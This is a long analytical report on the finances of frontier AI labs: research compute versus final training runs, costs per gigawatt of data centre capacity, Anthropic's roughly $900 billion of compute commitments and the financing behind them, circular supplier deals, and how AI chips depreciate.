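If final runs take only a small share of research compute, a lab that learns from others which ideas work could skip most of the experiments and reach the same result for a fraction of the original cost. Such a lab should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not, as its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI is sceptical of the idea in general. Both Chinese labs still spend much more on experiments than on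 final runs, and leading labs can also copy, by reading published research and hiring from smaller rivals.

### Staff, shares and data

Computing is the largest cost at all three companies for which Epoch AI could break down total spending. The breakdown includes pay in shares but leaves out financing costs and paper losses on securities.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
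|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1bn (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Inference | $2.7bn (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9bn (30%), with other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | included with staff | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |
| **Total spending** | **$9.7bn** | **$314m** | **$312m** |
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |

The figures in the two Chinese columns come from prospectuses. Z.ai's research compute figure includes only payments to outside suppliers, so it omits the cost of machines the company owns.

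The Anthropic column is much less reliable because it comes from The Information's report of internal projections from December 2025, which the company labelled optimistic. Epoch AI calculated total spending by adding the projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue. That loss excludes depreciation, interest and tax. If Anthropic also excluded pay in shares, as many companies do in this measure, the staff figure is too low. Epoch AI derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40 per cent, assuming that the other 60 per cent all went on computing.

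Labs also buy data. They pay publishers for the right to use their archives and pay specialists to write and check training tasks. Epoch AI does not separate these payments, but they presumably sit in the "other" row, along with marketing, rent and everything else. That whole row equals 61 per cent of spending on research compute at MiniMax and 26 per cent at Z.ai, so data must cost both companies considerably less than computing does.

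Staff and research compute depend on each other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and chips need someone to decide what to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the chips alone raises progress by 37 per cent, and doubling the labour alone raises it by 46 per cent. If AI tools double what each researcher can do, each extra chip also becomes 46 per cent more useful, and it stays more useful than before until the lab has doubled its chips too. Tadepalli therefore expects labs to buy more research compute as their AI improves. On this basis he disputes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He puts AI's share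 below half once the extra computing is included.

A lab that followed the formula would spend 55 per cent of its research budget on labour. Anthropic spent at most 41 per cent in 2025, a figure that assumes its entire combined row went to research staff. The exponents are rough guesses, and AI agents complicate the comparison because a lab pays for their labour in chip time.

### The growth of total compute spending

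*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares the two largest independent labs. Anthropic's spending on computing grew about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grew about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate.

Other reports of Anthropic's S-1 support the latest figure. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, compute and infrastructure costs were 58 per cent of third-quarter revenue, which Rijo puts at $17.0 billion, so they came to about $9.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* gives the total for the first half of 2026, so the company spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two together.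 The leaked figures for 2025 also fit, since research compute and inference add up to $6.8 billion, and two years of fourfold growth from $433 million gives $6.9 billion.

The growth in OpenAI's computing spending is harder to check. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of the $34 billion of costs in OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. That is a similar sum, though some of the payments may have been for other things. An increase from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2026 would mean growth of 2.7 times a year.

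The Anthropic series counts the expense that the company's accounts call "compute and infrastructure", which covers computing used in the period and excludes promised future payments. The series is in dollars, and spending can grow faster than computing power when a lab buys expensive capacity at short notice, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended*. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for such short-term capacity. If that capacity cost one and a half times the long-term price, the quarter's computing would have cost $8.2 billion under long-term contracts, and spending would have grown 4.0-fold a year since 2023 instead of 4.2-fold.

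The series also combines research with inference, so it cannot show how fast research compute is growing. Inference must now take a much smaller share of revenue than the 60 per cent in the 2025 projections, because at that rate it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that $9.9 billion went to research.

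Final runs were probably a small part of Anthropic's development costs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites the company's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. At Grok 4's price of about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, such a run would cost less than $100 million, and ten would cost less than $1 billion. However, one or two of the models could have been much larger, and a run with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more per operation.

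### Which model should pay for shared research?

Research compute is reported as a total for a company over a period, so calculating the cost of one model requires deciding which work belongs to it. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on research compute in a year and releases two models, a small reasoning model and a flagship that reuses the small model's training methods. The lab also abandons a full-size run that was meant to become the flagship.

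| Work | Cost, $m | Running total for the flagship, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship's final run | 200 | 200 |
| Trials and synthetic data for the flagship | 350 | 550 |
| Abandoned full-size run | 350 | 900 |
| Reasoning experiments, split equally between the two models | 300 | 1,050 |
| Research that led to neither model, split by size of final run | 700 | 1,517 |
| Small reasoning model's final run | 100 | 1,517 |

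The flagship cost $200 million or $1.5 billion, depending on which costs are counted. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek published for V3 covers only the first row, the final training run.

There is a good case for including the abandoned run. The lab could not know that the run would fail, and if one full-size run in three fails, it pays for an average of one and a half runs per successful model. But a rival that knew what had gone wrong could build the flagship without paying for the failure. Oil companies face the same question with dry wells, and US accounting rules allow them either to write off a dry well at once or to add its cost to that of the successful ones.

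The cost of the reasoning experiments is harder to assign because both models needed them. Built on its own, the flagship would have cost $1.2 billion, including these experiments but before any share of the general research. Once the small model exists, the flagship adds only $900 million. Similarly, the small model costs $400 million alone, or $100 million if the lab is building the flagship anyway. Using the higher figure for both models counts the experiments twice, and using the lower figure for both leaves them out. Splitting the cost of the experiments equally gives the correct total, but so does any other split.

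Dividing research costs among models in proportion to their final runs can give odd results, though it looks more objective. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 this way would add about ten dollars of research to each dollar of final-run cost, bringing the cost of GPT-4.5 to about $4 billion. OpenAI's first reasoning models would be assigned very little, since Epoch AI assumes that each took between 1 and 30 per cent of the computing used for the model it was built on. Yet OpenAI used the reasoning models' training method to build GPT-5, and did not build it at GPT-4.5's scale.

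The right cost figure depends on who is using it. A rival that wants to copy the flagship and already knows how needs to count only the costs in the first row or two of the table. A lab deciding whether to start the final run should count only the money it has not yet spent, which excludes the failed run and the old experiments. An investor judging whether the lab can cover its costs has to include everything, and can avoid dividing the costs among models by comparing the company's total research spending with its total revenue over several years.

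## Who buys the chips and data centres, and what the labs have promised to pay

Most of the computing the labs pay for runs on machines that other companies bought. Those companies measure a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, because the power supply limits how many chips the site can hold. One gigawatt is enough to power a city the size of San Francisco, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*.

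### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion in total. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The remaining fifth pays for the building, its power supply and its cooling. The table divides the equipment cost further, using the proportions that Cottier and colleagues found for AI clusters up to 2023, and rounds to the nearest half billion dollars.

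| Part of a one-gigawatt data centre | Share of cost | $bn |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | 15 |
| Rest of the servers | 26% | 10 |
| Network between servers | 15% | 5.5 |
| Building, power supply and cooling | 20% | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **38** |

The split between chips, servers and network is the least certain part of the table, because it comes from older hardware.

Anthropic's contracts provide a check on the other figures. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy slightly more than one gigawatt of systems built around Google's TPU chips. Five separate projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centre space, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, the loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, roughly three-quarters of it for equipment. The building figure is a minimum, since developers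 usually add their own money to what they borrow.

Other estimates are closer to this second total. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The same article cites the consultancy McKinsey, which projects that data centre demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 at a cost approaching $7 trillion, which is also about $45 billion per gigawatt. A reasonable range is $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, depending largely on which chips a site uses.

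Labs now state their plans in gigawatts, so the price per gigawatt gives a rough idea of what the plans would cost to build. Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the eleven months to early September 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $560 billion, far more than the company had ever raised.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are the largest buyers of chips and data centres. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors it would spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure that year. Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, gave no figure for the calendar year but spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, including finance leases. If Microsoft kept up that pace, the four companies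 would spend about $650 billion in 2026. The other three companies' figures are early plans, which companies revise as the year goes on. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year.

Only part of this money pays for training. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. Alphabet and Meta use AI chips to rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos, while Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also rent capacity to many other businesses. Some of each year's spending goes on land and power connections for sites that will open years later. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier labs. The labs split the computing they do get between inference and research, and at OpenAI in 2024 the final training runs took only about a tenth of the research share.

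### How Anthropic's total reached $900 billion

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about an eightieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Its compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years, came to $895.4 billion in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. That is almost two thousand times as much. About $447.5 billion of the commitments falls due by the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

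A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. These figures come from the company and cover computing and supporting infrastructure, most of which Anthropic has not yet received, so the total is not a debt it owes today.

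Anthropic had earlier told investors, in December 2025, that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. On 6 September 2026 The Information published a much larger total, $517 billion, by adding up deals announced since October 2025 at their maximum value. Its reporters had to rely on public statements and earlier reporting, and some of those numbers did not match the contracts. Press reports had put Anthropic's agreement with Google's cloud business at $200 billion over five years. In the October S-1 it was a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, though Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, cautions that the two figures may cover different agreements. The SpaceX deal was larger in the S-1, at as much as $120.5 billion, compared with $45 billion in the September tally.

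The October filing left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of purchase commitments with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It excludes $125.2 billion of rent on leased chips.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts and as much as $750 billion in all. Judging by the published amounts, the $475 billion appears to consist of $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, accounting for most or all of the remaining $85 billion. Adding the chip rent and the top of the TPU estimate brings the sum to $750 billion. Tully's $630 billion covers seven contracts. He found that 70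 per cent of their value is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Date, 2026 | Total | What it counts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September | $517bn | Deals announced since October 2025, at maximum value | The Information, in Parekh |
| 26 October | $542bn–$567bn | Purchase commitments and estimated TPU payments, without chip leases | Forlini |
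| 26 October | up to $750bn | Cloud contracts, chip leases and estimated TPU payments | Kahn |
| 27 October | $630bn | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment | Tully |
| 28 October | about $800bn | A round figure for all compute commitments | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | All purchase and lease commitments, without estimated payments | Radar Digital |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

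The company's own total is higher than Kahn's even though it omits the TPU estimate. Without that estimate, Kahn's contracts come to about $600 billion. The other $300 billion presumably consists of data centre buildings, power and smaller suppliers, as well as contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged in the meantime. Growth has been very fast on any measure. Global Data Center Hub gives fixed or minimum purchase commitments of $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 and $265.6 billion six months later, and new agreements after June added about $245 billion more. (Forlini dates the whole $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right if the year-end figure was $54.6 billion.)

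Anthropic told investors that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions that have not yet been met, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or sits in contracts with termination rights. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Almost all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. Subtracting it leaves $681.6 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which the $895.4 billion total omits. Based on the filing, Anthropic therefore must pay about $680 billion and expects to pay up to about $1.07 trillion.

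### A cloud rental

Anthropic signed its current cloud agreement with Amazon in April 2026 and must spend at least $110.0 billion under it between May 2026 and April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

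Spread evenly, the minimum would bring Amazon $11 billion a year. The full amount equals about 19 per cent of the $578 billion of business that Amazon's cloud division reported as signed but not yet delivered at the end of September. Amazon still has to build and power the machines before it can collect the money.

The agreement with Google has a similar clause and a minimum of $121.3 billion through July 2033. The agreement with Microsoft has a minimum of $44.9 billion and also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other firms were arriving late. The three agreements total $276.2 billion, or 31 per cent of Anthropic's commitments on 2 November. Anthropic's customers have promised it far less, about $10.8 billion at the end of June according to Kahn, and many can reduce their use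 with little or no notice.

### A chip lease with Broadcom's guarantee

Anthropic leases its first gigawatt of TPU systems through AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. According to Epoch AI, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend the company $34.5 billion. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips as they arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans, and the racks serve as security if the rent stops.

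The lenders form three groups that take different risks.

| Group | Loan | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom helps to design the chips and earns money when Google's customers use more of them. It promised to cover the A1 and A2 lenders' losses, reportedly up to $29 billion, an arrangement called a backstop. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle had borrowed the full amount and repaid none of it, and the racks then sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of that plus $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would lose their whole $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would be repaid in full, the B lenders would recover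 $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. Broadcom could also take over the lease and use or re-let the chips. Its exposure therefore depends on how quickly used chips lose value.

The guarantee makes the borrowing cheaper. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Part of that difference reflects the order of repayment, so the guarantee alone saves less than $660 million a year.

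A larger deal followed on 26 October. Blackstone and three banks (Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley) are financing a second company of the same kind, which will lease Broadcom chips to Anthropic from 2027. According to Dina, the deal is worth $63 billion, and Broadcom has again agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

The buildings have a separate chain of contracts. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites in Epoch AI's study, project companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent to build the data centre. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents it from them for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying, and in return it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Macquarie says its infrastructure funds and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, will own another group of data centres for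 Anthropic and provide most of the equity for each project.

Some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements last 20 years, with payments that rise annually and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover. The chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic will have to fill those buildings with several more generations of chips, and it has not yet signed contracts for most of them.

### The SpaceX agreements

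Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month from May 2026 to May 2029, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The fee was lower in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The $45 billion in the September tally is 36 months at the full price.

The two companies enlarged the deal several times up to October. The bill will be about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, and the maximum is $120.5 billion. There are now two agreements. Neither side can cancel one until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After those dates, the 90-day notice period applies.

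Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements by the end of May 2027. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe at most about $19 billion from December onwards, or six months at $3.1 billion a month. Some published totals add the whole $120.5 billion to Amazon's $110 billion, even though Anthropic can end the first commitment within months and is bound to the second for ten years.

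Cape Fear Advisors point out that the SpaceX agreements cost more per month than any other contract Anthropic names does on average, and assume that Anthropic will drop them first once its own leased capacity opens. SpaceX therefore risks losing a large source of revenue. In the third quarter a single unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion, or 34.5 per cent of its revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, which says it spent almost exactly that amount on short-term computing in the same quarter.

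### OpenAI's $750 billion plan

OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in 2026. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the figure to people familiar with the company's plans in August. This leaked forecast includes whatever OpenAI hopes to buy, while Anthropic's $451.6 billion up to 2030 counts only signed contracts. OpenAI also told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, which would cost about $1.1 trillion to build and equip at $38 billion per gigawatt. The spending forecast is lower partly because a company that rents pays over the life of the machines, so some payments would fall after 2030.

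Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in November 2025 of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The forecast is lower but covers a shorter period, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI has scaled back its plans. It still implies a steep rise in spending. If it starts with 2026, for which OpenAI has committed about $50 billion, the remaining $700 billion would average $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

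The best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is behind schedule. The main campus already supplies OpenAI with computing, but Palladium (2026) reported in July that the site's 1.2 gigawatts, due in March 2026, might not have full power until the middle of 2027. OpenAI and its partners had drafted documents and secured finance to add almost another gigawatt there, but the expansion did not go ahead. OpenAI is also having a harder time with investors than Anthropic. Its listing has been postponed, and its latest funding round was still incomplete in early December.

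### Where the money comes from

Four kinds of funding pay for the labs' computing: new shares, convertible notes, ordinary debt and money from suppliers.

Equity is the largest source of funding so far. Investors who buy new shares receive part of the company and have no right to repayment. By late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Its May 2026 round of $65 billion included $15 billion from hyperscalers, as well as investment from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, as the investor GIC announced. The November listing raised about $79.4 billion more before fees. Anthropic also gave the banks that ran the sale a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price.

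Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older Anthropic notes that carry no interest. They have not converted because that would take Amazon's stake above an agreed limit of 12 per cent. When the notes fall due, Amazon can deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic for its models instead of receiving cash. Labs like convertible notes because they bring in money early and may never need repaying. But the notes can distort a lab's accounts, as they did in the first half of 2026, when a revaluation led to Anthropic's net loss.

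Anthropic itself relies little on ordinary debt. It had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit at the end of September, according to Sean. The companies that own the chips and buildings borrow heavily and repay the debt with Anthropic's lease payments. Companies with large profits from other businesses are also seeking outside money. Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share sale in October to pay for AI, according to Radar Digital.

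Suppliers are the remaining source, and their terms tie the money to purchases.

| Supplier | Shares bought under the 2026 agreement | Further financing on offer | Anthropic's payments to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn | up to $20bn | at least $121.3bn for cloud services |
| Amazon | $5.0bn | up to $15bn | at least $110.0bn for cloud services |
| Broadcom | none | up to $42bn | rent on leased chips |

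Amazon releases its $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. Google's $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on conditions in its computing contracts, and Anthropic had drawn none of it by 30 June. The Broadcom facility exists specifically to help with rent. The chip designer AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside an order for two gigawatts of its chips, according to Forkast.

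### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics call these arrangements circular. In the simplest version, a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the supplier's machines. The supplier then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. It may also report a gain on its stake in the lab if investors value the lab more highly because of its growing capacity. In the late 1990s, telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent customers the money to buy their products. Their sales looked healthy until the customers failed, and the makers lost both the sales and the loans.

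Anthropic's deals share some of these features. Amazon provides further money only as Anthropic takes on more capacity, and AMD's investment came with an order. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models, so payments run both ways. The same chips can also appear in several companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors found the details of the AI XPV vehicle spread across four other companies' filings, and adding up each company's announcements would count the same demand several times.

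The main reply is that the suppliers' money is too small to explain the purchases. Google's investment, in shares and further financing, comes to $30 billion, a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic owes it for cloud services. Amazon's comes to $20 billion, or 18 per cent of the minimum it is owed. Anthropic has to find the rest from customers and other investors. Customers have more than covered its running costs in cash, and operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use. Some of those businesses are the suppliers themselves, which weakens the reply a little. But Anthropic still holds nearly all the money it has ever raised, so it has not relied on its suppliers' investments to cover its running costs.

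So the claim that demand is inflated does not fit Anthropic's 2026 spending very well. It is stronger for later years, because the commitments are many times larger than current sales and the same few companies are exposed to them in several ways. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would lose a cloud customer and much of the value of its shares in Anthropic, and might also have to pay Fluidstack's rent. Broadcom would face claims under two guarantees just as many used chips came up for sale. These guarantees reduce each lender's risk by concentrating it in the suppliers. The claim may fit OpenAI's deals better, because its revenue is smaller and its planned spending larger.

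### Will financing limit computing?

In August 2026, Epoch AI examined whether financing limits the growth of frontier computing, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, made up of $34.5 billion for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were lending against expected growth. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

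The B lenders are the best evidence for this view, because they took on $4.5 billion of risk with no guarantee from Broadcom. But they supplied only 13 per cent of the total. Most of the money came from investors who could rely on Broadcom, so the study mainly shows that lenders will back a young lab if a richer company shares the loss. The partners say they want to extend the structure to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that would take $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as before, it would be liable for about $580 billion, roughly six times its two existing deals combined. The amount outstanding at any one time would be lower, since rent pays the loans down, but lenders would probably have to accept more unguaranteed risk.

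Financing conditions also changed after August. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with the small cloud companies he was describing. The $63 billion Broadcom deal closed its financing that same week. But Anthropic added a warning to its November filing that some suppliers depend on outside finance and could deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if that finance became unavailable. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck in its report on a panel of finance executives from three small cloud companies. A lab with Anthropic's revenue and Google's support can borrow almost as much as it wants through other companies, while a supplier such as Lambda or Nscale may struggle to fund the data centres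 it has promised to that lab.

Growth in AI computing could reach a limit for the whole economy before any single lab reaches its own. The leading labs have expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI computing by taking a growing share of it. Epoch AI says this can continue for only a few more years. After that, the labs can keep up their pace only if the whole industry builds faster. AI capital expenditure is already near $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks building faster would require "dramatic economic changes".

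## How fast AI chips lose their value

Most large owners of AI chips use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost evenly over the chips' useful life. For the $5 billion cluster from the earlier example, the annual charge depends heavily on the useful life its owner chooses.

| Useful life | Yearly charge | Value on the balance sheet after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.67bn | nothing |
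| 4 years | $1.25bn | $1.25bn |
| 6 years | $0.83bn | $2.5bn |

Total depreciation is $5 billion in every row, and the owner pays the full amount on the first day. But in each of the first three years, the owner reports $0.83 billion more profit with a six-year life than with a three-year one. Companies also depreciate buildings separately from equipment. Alphabet's 2025 annual report gives lives of seven to 40 years for data centre and office buildings and generally six years for servers and network equipment. If a fifth of the cluster's price were for a building with a 20-year life, and the rest were depreciated over six years, the annual charge would fall from $0.83 billion to $0.72 billion.

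### Accounting life, physical life and economic life

A chip's accounting life is its useful life in a company's books. Its physical life is the time until it breaks. Its economic life is the time during which it earns more than it costs to run.

A chip's economic life can be very long, because an owner who has already paid for it gains by running it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. Electricity for one chip in the example cluster costs about 10 cents an hour. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter test, in which revenue must also cover each year's share of the purchase price and the return that lenders and shareholders expect. A chip can fail that test and still be worth running, and much of the disagreement about AI chips comes from this difference. One side points to old chips that are busy, and the other asks whether those chips will earn back what they cost. In *How Old Are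 Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) argues that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

A shortage of electricity can end a chip's economic life early. Suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour and uses as much power as a new one that would earn $6. At a site with no spare power, replacing the old chip adds $4 an hour, or about $35,000 a year, so a $50,000 replacement pays for itself in under a year and a half. The owner would replace the old chip even though it still earns twenty times the cost of its electricity.

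Straight-line depreciation also assumes that a chip loses the same value every year, which is unlikely. In the table below, one of the example's $50,000 chips rents for $2.50 an hour in its first year, and customers use it 80 per cent of the time. The rent then falls by 28 per cent a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assumed chips lose value. The owner depreciates the chip over six years.

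| Year | Rent per hour | Earned after electricity | Depreciation | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $16,830 | $8,330 | +$8,500 |
| 2 | $1.80 | $11,930 | $8,330 | +$3,600 |
| 3 | $1.30 | $8,400 | $8,330 | +$70 |
| 4 | $0.93 | $5,850 | $8,330 | −$2,480 |
| 5 | $0.67 | $4,020 | $8,330 | −$4,310 |
| 6 | $0.48 | $2,700 | $8,330 | −$5,630 |

The chip earns $49,730 over six years, slightly less than it cost, and staff and interest would add to the loss. A six-year life is defensible because the chip still earns nearly five times the cost of its electricity in the last year. But it makes three-quarters of its earnings in the first three years, while the owner charges only half its cost as depreciation. After three years, the chip is still worth $25,000 on the balance sheet but has only about $12,600 left to earn.

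US accounting rules require a company to write down equipment when the cash it expects the equipment to generate falls below the equipment's book value. Rajgopal explains that the test usually applies to groups of assets, so earnings from new chips can cover a shortfall on old ones.

### How growth delays the charge

A fast-growing company's depreciation is far below its spending even when it assumes the right useful life for its chips. Suppose a company depreciates its chips over five years and spends $1 billion on them at the start of its first year, $3 billion in the second, and $9 billion in the third and each year after that.

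| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $bn | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Depreciation, $bn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

In the third year, the depreciation charge is a fifth of the total bought so far, or $2.6 billion, while spending is $9 billion. If spending stays at $9 billion a year, depreciation reaches that level only in the seventh year. If revenue also stopped growing after the third year, yearly profit would be $6.4 billion lower by the seventh.

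Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that the largest buyers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, would spend about $750 billion that year. Their combined yearly depreciation was about $116 billion, nearly double that of two years before. Some equipment has not started to depreciate, because the charge begins only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of such assets at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that extracts data from company filings. Meta had $50.5 billion under construction, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*.

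Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists quarterly depreciation and amortisation for Amazon's cloud division, AWS. These charges rose from 11 per cent of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15 per cent a year later and 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The division's operating margin was about 38 per cent at both the start and the end of that period, so AWS has absorbed the increase so far.

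### The useful lives that companies report

No company publishes a separate useful life for AI chips, which are grouped with servers and network equipment. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collected the figures below from annual reports, except those for Oracle and some of the older changes.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | to 6 years in 2023 | 2023 net income $3.0bn higher |
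| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment | from 6 to 5 for that equipment, January 2025 | 2025 net income $1.0bn lower |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | most equipment to 5.5, January 2025 | 2025 net income $2.6bn higher |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | longer lives between 2022 and 2024 | — |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | longer lives between 2022 and 2024 | — |
| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | 6 years | from 5 to 6, January 2023 | 2023 expenses $20m lower |

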